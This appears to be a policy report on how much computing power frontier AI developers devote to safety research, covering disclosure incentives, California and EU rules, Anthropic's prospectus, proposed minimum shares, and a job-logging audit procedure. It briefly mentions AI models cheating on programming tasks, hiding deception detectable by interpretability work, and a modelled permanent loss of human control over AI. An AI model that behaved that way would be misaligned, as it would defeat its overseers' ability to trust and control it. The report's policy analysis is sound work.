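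In its draft IPO filing, Anthropic warned that safety research competes with model development for limited compute, money and researchers, but did not disclose how much it had spent on that research, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. Anthropic may have omitted the amount on legal advice, or it may never have calculated one. OpenAI also filed confidentially in June, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic warns of AI's 'existential risk' to humans in its IPO filing* (2026). Legal caution could therefore help explain why OpenAI has described changes in its safety compute without giving a total, but no public statement confirms this.

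### The cost of going first

When the first developer discloses what share of its computing power goes to safety research, readers have no competitor's figure to compare it with. A share of 6 percent would look small beside the 20 percent OpenAI pledged, and a competitor at 2 percent could avoid the comparison by not disclosing its own.

Critics have already used Anthropic's disclosures against it. Nathan Calvin, who criticized the company over an AI bill it had drafted, compiled a list of its actions that troubled him. According to Mowshowitz, the list included the company's massive use of compute to speed up AI research and Claude's leading role in 26 percent of AI development tasks, a figure Anthropic itself had published.

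However, Calvin did not list the 6 percent figure, and it seems to have drawn little criticism elsewhere. Publishing it has apparently done Anthropic little harm so far. Going first also gave Anthropic an advantage, because other developers will now have to adopt its definition or explain why they prefer another. A company with a weaker reputation for safety might be criticized more for the same number.

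### When readers treat silence as bad news

Economic theory suggests that companies with good numbers should want to publish them, which puts pressure on the rest. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately studied sellers who know their product's quality and can choose whether to reveal it. If buyers can check claims at no cost, they assume that sellers who stay silent have poor products, so all but the worst sellers disclose.

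Suppose five firms devote 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 percent of their computing power to safety research. Readers know these five values but not which firm has which. Every firm wants readers to think its share is high, and readers assume that a silent firm has the average share of all the silent firms.

| Firms still silent | Readers' estimate for a silent firm | Firms that gain by disclosing |
|---|---|---|
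| 1%, 3%, 5%, 7%, 9% | 5% | 7% and 9% |
| 1%, 3%, 5% | 3% | 5% |
| 1%, 3% | 2% | 3% |
| 1% | 1% | None |

If no firm discloses, readers assume each firm's share is 5 percent. That is too low for the firms at 7 and 9 percent, so they disclose. Readers then lower their estimate for the others to 3 percent, which gives the firm at 5 percent a reason to disclose as well. The firm at 3 percent then discloses too. The last firm gains nothing by disclosing, but readers can now work out that its share is 1 percent.

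Frontier developers have not behaved as the theory predicts, and neither have Chinese developers in disclosing safety tests. The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases* reports that SemiAnalysis, a research firm, reviewed 857 models released by nine Chinese developers since 2021 and found no safety disclosure for 813 of them. The developers may have run tests privately, but if the theory's conditions held, developers with good results would have published them.

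### Why the process stops

Robert Verrecchia, an accounting researcher, showed in 1983 that when disclosure has a cost, such as giving useful information to competitors, firms disclose only if their number is good enough to make up for it. The table gives this cost in percentage points, so at a cost of 2.5, a firm discloses only if doing so raises readers' estimate of its share by more than 2.5 points.

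| Cost of disclosing | Firms that disclose | Firms that stay silent | Readers' estimate for a silent firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3%, 5%, 7%, 9% | 1% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 5%, 7%, 9% | 1%, 3% | 2% |
| 2.5 | 7%, 9% | 1%, 3%, 5% | 3% |
| 3.5 | 9% | 1%, 3%, 5%, 7% | 4% |
| 4.5 | None | All five | 5% |

If disclosure has a cost of 2.5 points, the firm at 5 percent would rather stay silent and let readers believe its share is 3 percent. A higher cost also makes silence look less bad, because readers know that a silent firm may have a respectable share.

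Ronald Dye, another accounting researcher, showed in 1985 that the process can also stop if readers suspect that a firm doesn't know its own number. OpenAI may have been in this position in 2024, since one of Kahn's sources said the company had never set clear metrics for its 20 percent pledge.

If readers can't check claims, a firm that devotes 1 percent of its computing power to safety research can claim 9 percent. Readers who realize this will ignore every claim, so a firm that really devotes 9 percent gains nothing by disclosing it. Dean and Larsen want developers to publish their figures through a channel that carries real liability, such as financial disclosures, partly because directors would then want to be sure the numbers were right. The legal risk would give readers a reason to believe the figures, but it may also discourage companies from publishing them.

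Even honest figures can mislead when firms define safety work differently. If a broad definition triples a firm's share, a firm at 3 percent under a narrow definition can truthfully report 9 percent, and readers can't distinguish it from a firm that reports 9 percent under the narrow one. Publishing the definition helps, but people can still disagree about how to apply it. Westover and Sheffield consider the boundary of capability work too fuzzy to classify perfectly, so they prefer to count too much as capability work rather than too little. If only one developer took this approach, it would look worse than its competitors.

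Unverifiable claims and disputed definitions explain why AI developers seldom disclose their safety spending better than the risks of disclosure do. Outsiders can't see the records of who used which chips and why, and the field has no standard method for classifying them. The risk of publishing one percentage was low enough that Anthropic took it shortly before a share sale.

The theory also assumes that every reader prefers a high safety share, but investors may not. Mills (2026) writes in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic are under pressure to keep improving their models to justify multi-trillion-dollar valuations. Mowshowitz thinks that Anthropic's filing plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. If investors dislike a high share and the public dislikes a low one, a firm has a reason not to disclose its share in either case.

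A developer's silence is therefore only weak evidence that its safety share is low. That evidence became slightly stronger in September 2026, because any developer with a much higher share under Anthropic's definition could then publish it and look better by comparison. None appears to have done so by the end of November, though ten weeks is not long to prepare such a figure.

### What is known about motives

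The public evidence does not establish why any particular company declined. Google DeepMind and Meta have not explained why they publish no safety share, and xAI did not reply to Olson. A company may also have several motives at once. In Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, says that many of the industry's views on safety are "very genuinely held", but that commercial considerations matter too. Kristy Loke, a researcher at King's College London, sees both safety concerns and commercial anxiety behind the calls for a slowdown, though neither she nor von Thun was discussing safety compute.

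Anthropic's motives for publishing are also uncertain. Anthropic wrote in its post that it wanted to give the public, third parties and governments a better view of AI development. The figures also supported Amodei's call for a slowdown and may have helped Anthropic's reputation before the share sale. Anthropic has not said why it published a compute figure in September after refusing to give a staff number in March.

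## What laws, regulators and share prospectuses require

Anthropic published its 6 percent figure voluntarily. California and the European Union already require frontier developers to report a good deal about safety, and New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties in 2027. But these rules mainly cover risks, tests and incidents. None of the documents in the table has to include how much compute, money or staff a company devotes to safety.

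| Rule | What a developer must report | Who receives it | From |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California), framework | How it assesses and limits catastrophic risk | The public | January 2026 |
| SB 53, transparency report | Results of risk assessments for a new model | The public | January 2026 |
| SB 53, internal-use summary | Risks from models the company uses itself | A state office, in confidence | January 2026 |
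| SB 53, incident report | Critical safety incidents | A state office, in confidence | January 2026 |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Safety framework, information on new models, incidents | The public; the state for incidents | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act, technical documentation | Details of a model, including its training compute | Regulators, on request | August 2025 |
| EU code of practice, safety chapter | Risk framework and a report on each model | Regulators; the public may get a summary | August 2025 |

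### California and New York

Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) calls SB 53 the first frontier AI safety law in the United States. The law applies to companies that have trained, or started training, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. Most of its duties apply only to those that also had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. It doesn't require developers to publish any compute total.

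The act, reproduced in full in GovBuddy's *SB 53*, lists ten topics that a large developer must cover in its published framework. They include how the company reduces risks and what internal governance it uses to carry out its plans. A company could describe its safety budget under either topic, but it can comply without giving a number.

Including a number would also create a legal risk. Large developers must follow their own frameworks, and California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. If a company wrote into its framework that a fifth of its compute would go to safety research, a court might have to decide whether it had kept that promise. The penalty is small compared with what developers spend on compute, which for Anthropic was about $1 million every half hour in the first half of 2026. But a lawsuit would require the company to explain how it counts safety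 work, which OpenAI has never had to do for its 2023 pledge.

Developers do not have to publish the share of their computing power that goes to safety research, but SB 53 may apply to any figure they do publish. The law prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. Deliberately inflating the figure could therefore break the law.

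Large developers must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models, by default every three months. These summaries are exempt from public records requests. The act does not require them to describe the resources behind the assessments, though a company might mention a shortage of monitoring staff.

The act protects employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents if they report to the attorney general a violation or a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk. This could help a researcher who reports that their team had too little compute to test a dangerous model. But a refused request for compute would probably not qualify unless the refusal broke a promise in the company's framework or led to such a danger.

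In the act's findings, California's legislature called for "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting". The act requires reports but largely lets each company choose its own methods and measures, so readers might not be able to compare two companies' safety resources even if both described them in their frameworks.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* says New York and California both require developers to publish safety frameworks and system cards, which are reports on a model's abilities and risks. New York gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Faster reporting would help a regulator respond, but it wouldn't show how much the developer had spent on preventing the incident.

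### The European duty to provide resources

The EU's AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to document the compute used to train each model and to give this information to regulators on request. This is the only compute figure that the rules in the table require, and it is a total for each model that doesn't separate safety work from the rest.

Developers of the most capable models must also assess and reduce systemic risks, meaning large-scale harms that a model could cause. They can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta declined to sign.

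The chapter's eighth commitment covers responsibility for systemic risk inside a company. Signatories to the code must give the people responsible for managing these risks appropriate staff, money, access to information and compute, and senior management must oversee the allocation. An appendix adds that teams evaluating models need enough compute for long tests, parallel runs and repeats.

This commitment obliges signatories to provide resources, but not to disclose how much they provide. Suppose two signatories each have 100 units of research compute, and one gives its safety teams 3 units while the other gives them 12. Both comply if the amounts are appropriate for the risks their models pose, and neither has to publish its figure.

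The code also sets no minimum share. A developer that tripled its research compute could leave its safety compute unchanged and still comply, provided its models became no more dangerous, even though its safety share would fall by two-thirds. If its models became much more dangerous, even a constant share might be too little. The code's test is arguably better than a fixed percentage because it depends on the danger rather than on the company's growth, but outsiders can't apply it without knowing both the developer's safety resources and the risks its models pose.

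Regulators are better able to check. Signatories give the European Commission's AI Office their full risk frameworks, which describe who is responsible for managing systemic risk. They publish summaries only where this helps to assess or reduce the risks. Since August 2026 the Commission has also been able to demand information and fine companies up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. It could reasonably ask a signatory how much compute its safety teams have, since it can hardly judge whether the amount is appropriate without knowing it. The company could still ask the Commission to keep the answer confidential.

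### Inquiries and voluntary commitments in 2026

Official inquiries can obtain figures that no law requires a company to publish. In 2026 the European Commission sent information requests, and Senator Josh Hawley opened an inquiry into OpenAI. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection and competition law, began an inquiry covering several developers the same year. Axios reported that Hawley's inquiry concerned the Hugging Face break-in and that the FTC's concerned AI safety. Both subjects could lead to questions about safety staff or compute, but it is not publicly known whether any of the three inquiries asked for figures on either.

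The answers might not become public either. The FTC normally keeps its questions and the documents it collects confidential, and the Commission must protect business secrets. Hawley could publish what OpenAI tells him, but a senator's letter doesn't force a company to give a number, as OpenAI's reply to the five senators showed in 2024. None of the inquiries appears to have made any company's safety share public by the end of November.

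Six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord in September 2026. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor could check the share of computing power that goes to safety research if a company calculated it, but the reported terms do not include publishing that figure.

Anthropic's policy proposals go further than current law. The company wants developers to publish regular reports on their overall risks and hire independent evaluators, and it wants governments to be able to block dangerous models. But its summary of the proposals does not mention reporting safety spending or compute. The rules would cover companies that train sufficiently large models and have either more than $500 million in AI revenue or more than $1 billion in AI research and development costs. A regulator might therefore need to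 know a company's total research spending, but not how much of it went to safety.

### What Anthropic's prospectus shows

A company that sells shares to the US public must file a prospectus with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Anthropic's filing contains the most detailed official account so far of what a frontier developer spends on compute. According to the leaked draft described by the Los Angeles Times, Anthropic had $12.65 billion in operating expenses in 2025, of which $7.33 billion was compute. Epoch AI had estimated operating expenses of $9.7 billion, almost a quarter too low, and compute spending of $6.8 billion, about 7 percent too low.

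*Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, published by Tom's Hardware, breaks down the company's costs for the first half of 2026. The first two amounts in the table come from the filing, and the next two are the outlet's estimates.

| Use of compute | Cost | Part of the total |
|---|---|---|
| All compute and infrastructure | $8.95 billion | 100% |
| Serving paying customers | $2.38 billion | At most 27% |
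| Free access to Claude | At most $0.64 billion | At most 7% |
| Training, research and internal use | At least $5.93 billion | At least 66% |
| Safety research | Not given separately | Unknown |

Anthropic's reported research and development spending rose about fivefold from the first half of 2025. The figure combines training, research into new models and the company's own use of Claude, so an investor can't tell how much of the increase went to safety. Even the total for research is uncertain, because the company's use of Claude includes work unrelated to research. Anthropic calls its compute "a single, shared resource" and doesn't explain in the filing how it divides that compute among these uses.

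Applying Anthropic's 6 percent figure to the full $5.93 billion gives about $356 million of compute for safety research, or roughly 4 percent of Anthropic's compute costs. The earlier estimate, which assumed that research took 60 percent of compute spending, was somewhat lower at $320 million. The $356 million excludes safety salaries, and it would be smaller if a large part of the $5.93 billion was ordinary internal use.

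The prospectus has much more on risks than on the cost of reducing them. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* counts 88 risk factors over 93 pages. Anthropic warns, for example, that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. That would be a shortage of time. To learn whether safety teams were also short of compute, an investor would need their budgets and the requests the company turned down.

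Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports another warning in the draft, that Anthropic may be unable to train competitive models or serve its customers if it fails to divide its compute effectively across workloads. Both consequences are commercial, although the draft also warned of competition for compute between safety research and model development.

Some safety costs would not appear even in a separate line for safety research. Anthropic disclosed in the filing that it had delayed training a powerful model over security concerns, according to The Indian Express. A company can lose revenue and its lead over competitors through such a delay without spending more on research.

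### When securities law would require a figure

US securities law has no specific rule on safety spending. Accounting rules require companies to report their total research and development costs, but not to break them down by purpose. Whether Anthropic must disclose a safety figure therefore depends mostly on whether the figure is material and whether its filing would mislead investors without it.

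The Supreme Court held in *TSC Industries v. Northway* (1976) that a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Companies don't have to disclose every material fact, but a prospectus must include those that specific rules call for and those needed to keep its other statements from being misleading.

The case for materiality is mixed on size alone. The estimated $356 million is about 2 percent of Anthropic's $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, which seems minor, but it is also about half of its $693 million operating loss for the same period. An investor who saw safety research as a cost that Anthropic could cut or expand might want to know how it compares with the loss.

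A large planned change would probably matter more than the current amount. If Anthropic had raised the safety share of research compute from 6 to 20 percent in that half year, about $830 million of compute would have moved from other research to safety. Anthropic says customers want more compute than it has, so it could not easily have replaced this capacity. Companies must discuss known trends that are reasonably likely to have a material effect on their results, and a firm plan for a shift of that size could qualify.

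A company could also mislead investors by describing its safety work in general terms. If it called safety research a major use of its compute when the true share was 1 percent, it might have to give the number or change the claim. Courts have allowed lawsuits over warnings that presented a problem as only possible when it had already happened. A developer that had cut its safety teams' compute to serve customers could face such a lawsuit if it warned only that it might have to. There is no public evidence that Anthropic did this.

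A narrower accounting rule could make a figure compulsory. Public companies must disclose a business segment's significant expenses if those expenses count toward the segment's profit and the company's top decision-maker regularly receives the amounts. If Anthropic's leadership began to receive such a figure for safety every quarter, the company might have to publish it. A one-off measurement of compute for one week in July would not trigger the rule. The rule could give companies a reason not to track safety costs regularly.

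While reviewing a filing, the SEC's staff can also ask a company to substantiate its business claims or expand its discussion of risks, according to National Law Review's *Anthropic's S-1*. Anthropic left its table of contractual obligations blank in its first public filing, then filled it in a week later with commitments of $895.4 billion. It isn't known whether the staff prompted this, and companies also revise filings for their own reasons. The SEC usually publishes its letters to a company some weeks after it clears a share sale, so outsiders may later learn whether the staff asked about safety spending.

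Anthropic has another reporting duty because it is a public benefit corporation. Its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests with the interests of people affected by its conduct and with its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law requires the company to report to shareholders at least every two years on its progress toward that purpose, including factual information. But the board chooses the standards for measuring progress, so it can decide whether the report includes the share of computing power that goes to safety research.

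## The case for and against mandatory reporting

Anthropic's board can leave safety spending out of its public benefit report because the board chooses the report's standards. A mandatory reporting rule would remove that choice by requiring every frontier developer to publish its safety share under a common definition, or at least give the figure to a regulator. A stricter rule could also set a minimum share, and several objections to reporting apply mainly to that minimum.

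### The argument for a duty

The case for mandatory reporting starts with who bears the risk. If a frontier model helps someone build a weapon or escapes its developer's control, most of the victims will not be the developer's customers or shareholders. Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, warn that companies seeking a competitive edge may cut corners on safety and leave the rest of society with the consequences. A developer pays the full cost of its safety research but receives only part of the benefit, so it will tend to do less than the public would want, even if its leaders are sincere. Fear of lawsuits and lost customers gives it a reason to do more, and nobody has measured the size of the shortfall.

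Promises could make up for this if outsiders could check them. More than three years after OpenAI's 20 percent pledge, outsiders can't tell whether the company is keeping it. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that makes inaccurate claims about its safeguards, according to CNA's *Do AI companies have to disclose dangerous incidents?* But without data, investigators have little reason to suspect one claim about safety resources more than another.

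Comparable figures would also let people act on differences between companies and changes over time. A researcher with two job offers could see which company gives its safety teams more chips, and an investor could ask why the share of a developer's computing power going to safety had halved. Voluntary disclosure hasn't made this possible, because most companies publish nothing and those that do publish use different definitions. It is uncertain how much people would respond to comparable figures. Anthropic published its 6 percent figure only in September 2026, and there is no sign yet that it has affected anyone's choice of employer or investment.

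Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that developers regularly report how they divide their compute between capability research, safety research and customers, and that outside auditors verify the reports. He argues that almost any limit on AI development depends on such verified reports, since a company could otherwise do the prohibited work on unmonitored chips. Enforcing a minimum safety share would depend on them too. Suppose a developer reports 100 units of compute, with 10 for safety, but uses another 50 for capability research without telling the auditors. Its real safety share is 6.7 percent, but a regulator who saw only the report would think it had met a 10 percent minimum.

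Lifland says he has medium confidence in the proposal. His argument shows that a minimum requires measurement, but not whether there should be a minimum or how high it should be.

### The call for a third of research budgets

The best-known proposal for minimum safety spending came from a meeting of scientists from China and the West at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, in October 2023. In a statement that appears in the Center for Human-Compatible AI's *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), the 19 signatories called on leading developers to commit at least a third of their AI research and development spending to safety. They also asked governments to fund academic and nonprofit research on AI safety and governance in at least the same proportion.

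Bengio and colleagues made nearly the same request in a 2024 paper in *Science*. Four of the paper's 25 authors, Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang, had also convened the Ditchley meeting, so the two calls are not independent.

The paper argues that problems such as overseeing very capable systems and understanding how they reach decisions need dedicated research, because training bigger models won't solve them and makes some of them worse. It estimates that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety, so more work could bring progress. It also argues that preparing too late would do far more harm than preparing too early.

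These are good reasons to spend more, but they don't show that the share should be a third rather than a fifth or a half. The authors describe a third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities", which can be true only if much of the budget goes to neither safety nor capabilities. If the rest all went to capabilities, they would get twice as much as safety. The figure makes most sense as a statement that safety should be a main purpose of AI research, not as an estimate of what safety requires.

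*How to pace the US frontier*, a more recent proposal from the AI Futures Project, a research group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, uses a different total. It suggests a minimum of about 5 percent of all compute at first, rising to perhaps 25 percent. The table compares these proposals with the main figures available for developers.

| Proposal or figure | Safety share | Of what |
|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, and the Ditchley statement | At least a third | AI research and development budget |
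| AI Futures Project | 5%, later about 25% | All compute |
| OpenAI's 2023 pledge | 20% | Compute secured by July 2023 |
| Anthropic, one week in July 2026 | 6% | Research compute |
| Glass.ai's count at four developers | At most 3.4% | All employees |

A third is more than five times Anthropic's 6 percent, but a research budget also includes salaries and other costs, and safety may get a larger share of those. Suppose a developer gives safety 6 percent of its research compute and divides its research budget as OpenAI did in 2025, when compute made up about $8 billion of $19 billion. To reach a third of the whole budget, the developer would have to spend about 53 percent of the rest on safety. If compute made up more than 71 percent of the budget, the developer couldn't reach a third even by spending all the rest on safety.

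Different definitions of safety work account for part of the gap. Bengio and colleagues include work on bias, defenses against misuse and "ethical use", some of which Anthropic may not have counted. But this work would have to be very large to raise Anthropic's share from 6 percent to a third. A one-third minimum applied to compute alone would have moved about $1.6 billion of Anthropic's research compute to safety in the first half of 2026.

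The AI Futures Project's proposed 25 percent is also far above current practice. Anthropic uses 6 percent of its research compute for safety, or roughly 4 percent of its total compute, so it would have to increase that share about sixfold. Its current share is close to the proposed starting minimum of 5 percent, but the AI Futures Project would count only research whose results the company publishes.

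The forum post *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026) bases its 25 percent target on nuclear plants, where safety often takes 20 to 30 percent of capital costs. That money mostly pays for known safety measures, so that share is weak evidence of how much research an unsolved problem like AI safety needs.

### Gan's model of a compute split

None of these proposals comes with an estimate of how much risk a larger share would remove. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), by Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, presents a model that produces such estimates. In the model, a single developer divides its compute among capability research, safety research and customers over the 18 months in which AI progresses from automating all coding to outperforming top human experts at almost everything. Capability research starts with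 50 percent of compute, safety research with 5 percent and customers with 45 percent, and total compute doubles every six months.

The catastrophe in the model is a permanent loss of human control over AI. The danger grows as AI becomes more capable, and safety research builds up knowledge, S, that reduces it:

risk per month = underlying risk × e^(−S)

Each increase of about 0.69 in S halves the remaining monthly risk. Adding up the risk over the whole period gives a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). In the baseline, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute, and the rest has diminishing returns:

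speed of learning = 0.5 + 0.5 × √(safety share ÷ 5%)

Doubling the safety share from 5 to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth. Gan then asks how far a regulator could reduce the risk if customers gave up 11.5 percent of the value of the services they would have received during the 18 months. The table shows the results for two starting levels of risk.

| Policy | Safety share of all compute | If the risk starts at 75% | If it starts at 25% |
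|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% | 75% | 25% |
| Steady share, with compute taken from customers | 14.8% | 58% | 16% |
| Early share, with compute taken from customers | Over a third at first, falling to 5% | 51% | 14% |

Safety work helps more when it is done early, because the knowledge it produces protects against everything that comes later. Customers also lose less, because the models they give up access to are weaker and the developer has fewer chips at that point.

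Gan stresses that these numbers are not estimates. The 75 percent risk comes from an example by the AI Futures Project, whose authors chose it for illustration and said they were highly uncertain. In the same example, strict regulation lowers the risk to 40 percent. Gan assumes that a 12-month pause at the start would also lower it to 40 percent, then works out how productive safety research must be for that to happen. Under this assumption, the best early policy in the table leaves the risk at 51 percent. That result would be 58 percent if the pause lowered the risk only to 50 percent, and 43 percent if the pause lowered it to 30.

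The fall from 25 to 14 percent isn't separate evidence either, because Gan applies the same cut in H, about 49 percent, to a different starting risk. The model can't show that safety compute prevents catastrophes, because it assumes that safety research works. It also assumes that the danger ends after the 18 months. When Gan lets the danger continue, a steady share of compute for safety that meets the same limit on lost services leaves a 99 percent chance of catastrophe.

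The model is more useful for showing which facts a regulator would need. Under the baseline assumptions, customers should give up the extra compute if they can quickly use the chips that capability research later frees, but they should keep it if capability research takes more than about 64 percent of compute. According to Anthropic's share filing, at least 62 percent of its compute spending in 2025 went to uses other than serving paying customers, and at least 73 percent did in the first half of 2026.

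Gan concludes from the later figure that Anthropic should take extra safety compute from capability research. But the 73 percent includes free users and the company's internal use, so research alone could still be below 64 percent. The recommendation depends on research's share, which Anthropic doesn't report. Outsiders have even a rough bound on it only because the company decided to sell shares.

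### The precedent in health insurance

US health insurers already have to report the share of their income that serves a public purpose, and to meet a minimum. Since 2011, they have had to spend at least 80 percent of premiums on care for individuals and small employers, and 85 percent for large employers. Insurers that fall short must refund the difference, and they paid back about $1.1 billion for the first year. Regulators call the share the medical loss ratio:

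medical loss ratio = (medical claims + spending to improve care) ÷ (premiums − taxes and fees)

Suppose an insurer collects $100 million in premiums and pays $5 million in taxes and fees, $75 million in claims and $2 million for programs that improve care. Claims are 75 percent of premiums, but the official ratio adds the programs to claims and subtracts taxes and fees from premiums. That gives 77 ÷ 95, or 81 percent, so the insurer passes. As with a safety share, the result depends on what counts in the numerator and denominator. The law therefore had an association of state insurance regulators write common definitions, instead of letting each company choose its own.

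Even so, insurance brokers lobbied to take their commissions out of the calculation, and insurers wanted to count more of their spending on fraud prevention. In 2022 federal regulators tightened the rules after finding that some insurers had counted overhead as spending to improve care. Some had also passed surplus premiums to doctors and hospitals as bonuses with no clear link to quality, which raised the insurers' ratios and let them avoid refunds.

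The precedent shows that an industry can report such a ratio every year while people argue about its definition. But insurers have an easier task, because most of what they count is payments to outside doctors and hospitals, which leave invoices, while a developer classifies its own experiments. The insurers' minimum was also close to normal practice, and more than three-quarters of them met it in the first year. A one-third minimum for AI safety would probably be far above any frontier developer's current share.

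### Spending is not safety

A safety share measures effort rather than results, and evidence from health insurance suggests that requiring a minimum share could raise effort more than results. The economists Steve Cicala, Ethan Lieber and Victoria Marone found in 2019 that when insurers had to spend a minimum share of premiums on claims, those below it mostly complied by spending more on claims rather than lowering premiums. A developer below a compute minimum could similarly run larger safety experiments than it needed.

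This is a strong objection to judging developers by their safety share alone, but a weaker objection to publishing that share. A sudden fall would be worth asking about even if nobody knew the ideal level. The AI Futures Project would prefer to limit the risk itself, with outside assessors estimating how dangerous each company's work is. It concedes that this needs competent assessors who can resist pressure from companies, and that a compute share is easier to verify.

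### Relabelling

When companies are judged on the share of computing power they devote to safety, they have a reason to reclassify other work as safety research. If a law required 10 percent, a developer at 6 percent might reach it just by relabeling work that serves safety and capability equally.

Westover and Sheffield want a definition that still works when companies try to get around it. They point out that the safest choice would be to count everything an AI company does as capability work, but then nobody would learn anything about safety research. They accept some mistakes from a narrower definition in order to get a useful figure.

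The AI Futures Project proposes making developers publish the code and results from any compute they count toward the safety minimum. A company that counted capability research as safety research would then be paying for work whose benefits it had to share with competitors. But researchers might avoid using the company's best models and methods, which would make their safety work less relevant. The AI Futures Project would therefore let auditors approve exceptions, and start with a minimum low enough that it wouldn't matter much if companies used all of it for capability research.

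Relabelling is less of a problem for a rule that requires only reporting, since a company could publish a low number and still comply. Companies would still want to look good, so the rule should make them list dual-purpose work separately. Gan's model gives another reason to list it separately. When the regulator in the model chose among fixed policies, learning whether safety work also advances capability improved its choice much more than learning whether safety research was unusually unproductive.

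### Small companies

A company with ten employees can't easily hire people to classify its chip-hours. Bengio and colleagues want regulators to spare academic research and small, predictable models and to concentrate on the few most powerful systems. A reporting rule could follow this approach by applying only above a threshold, as California's law does for its strictest duties. Companies above the threshold already meter their chips, so most of the extra cost would come from classifying what the chips were used for.

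Revenue alone would be a poor threshold, because a new company with wealthy backers can train a frontier model before it sells anything. A threshold based on research spending or total compute would include such a company. A reporting rule could also borrow from insurance, where companies with fewer than 1,000 members in a market still report but don't owe refunds, because a few expensive patients could distort their ratio. A single large experiment could similarly distort a small developer's safety share.

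### Secrets

The objection that disclosure helps competitors is stronger against the AI Futures Project's rule that developers publish their code than against ordinary reporting, because an annual percentage gives competitors little they can use. Federal regulators publish insurers' ratios by company and state, though a breakdown of research compute might reveal more about a company's plans than an insurer's ratio does.

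A developer could also report to a regulator confidentially. Lifland thinks public disclosure is desirable but not essential, because auditors can enforce a limit without it. But confidential reports would not help investors and researchers compare companies. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the yearly share of computing power that goes to safety research and give the details only to regulators.

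### Reporting as a first step toward limits

Some opponents may worry more about what governments would do with the report than about the report itself. They have reason to, since Lifland openly presents disclosure as the first step toward slowing AI development. Someone who thinks a slowdown would be a mistake, or expects the government to handle one badly, could reasonably oppose creating tools for one.

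In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues are unsure whether the benefits of a slowdown would outweigh the harms, so they favor measures that would do little harm if the danger never appears. They also want to avoid putting more cautious developers at a disadvantage, or creating a regulator that could concentrate power in a few companies. They think governments should act now in several areas, including greater transparency. Their longer report, published by the Institute for Progress, proposes incentives for companies to move resources toward safety or wider use of AI, but only if automated AI research crosses a danger threshold.

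A duty to report safety compute could meet these criteria if it covered only the largest developers and set no minimum. It would also be fairer to cautious companies than voluntary disclosure, because no developer would have to go first. Requiring developers to devote at least a third of their compute to safety is much harder to justify on the same grounds, because it would be expensive even if the danger turned out to be small, and no one has yet shown that a third is the right amount.

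## How safety compute could be counted and audited

A reporting rule would need a procedure that every developer could follow and an outsider could check. Dean and Larsen set one out in November 2026. A company logs every job on its chips, sorts the jobs by type, adds up the compute each type used, and publishes the totals, which an independent auditor checks. Dean and Larsen designed the procedure to verify a slowdown in AI development, so its main result is the share of compute that goes to capability research. The safety share can be calculated from the same records, but small mistakes affect it much more.

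### Logging every job

The company first builds a database of everything that runs on its chips. Each entry gives the chip-hours, the type of chip, the time and the person or account responsible. The other details depend on the kind of work.

| Kind of work | What else the log contains |
|---|---|
| Research and development | Code and datasets, links to any jobs or AI agents it started, and a link to the agent that started it |
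| Serving customers | Model, amount of text, transcript, and whether the company later trains on the traffic |
| Internal use of models | Model, amount of text, transcript, and links to any research jobs it launched |
| Monitoring | Model, amount of text, transcript, and links to the work it checks |

The log leaves out transcripts where the company has agreed not to keep the data. For those jobs, an auditor could see which account used which model and how much, but not the purpose.

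AI agents now start many research jobs. An agent that spends a day planning a capability experiment uses chips in much the same way as a model answering a customer. If the company links each job to the agent that started it, it can count the agent's own compute as capability research too.

Suppose a small developer runs three research jobs in two weeks. The first trains a more capable model. The second is an interpretability experiment that looks for signs of deception inside a model. The third trains a model not to cheat on programming tasks, which makes it safer and more useful to customers.

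### Converting the chips to one unit

The three jobs run on different chips, so the developer can't simply add up their hours. The table converts them to hours on an H100, using Epoch AI's ratios for Nvidia's GB200 and Amazon's Trainium2.

| Job | Chip | Chip-hours | H100s per chip | H100-hours | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training run | GB200 | 160,000 | 2.5 | 400,000 | 80% |
| Interpretability experiment | H100 | 34,000 | 1 | 34,000 | 6.8% |
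| Training against cheating | Trainium2 | 100,000 | 0.66 | 66,000 | 13.2% |

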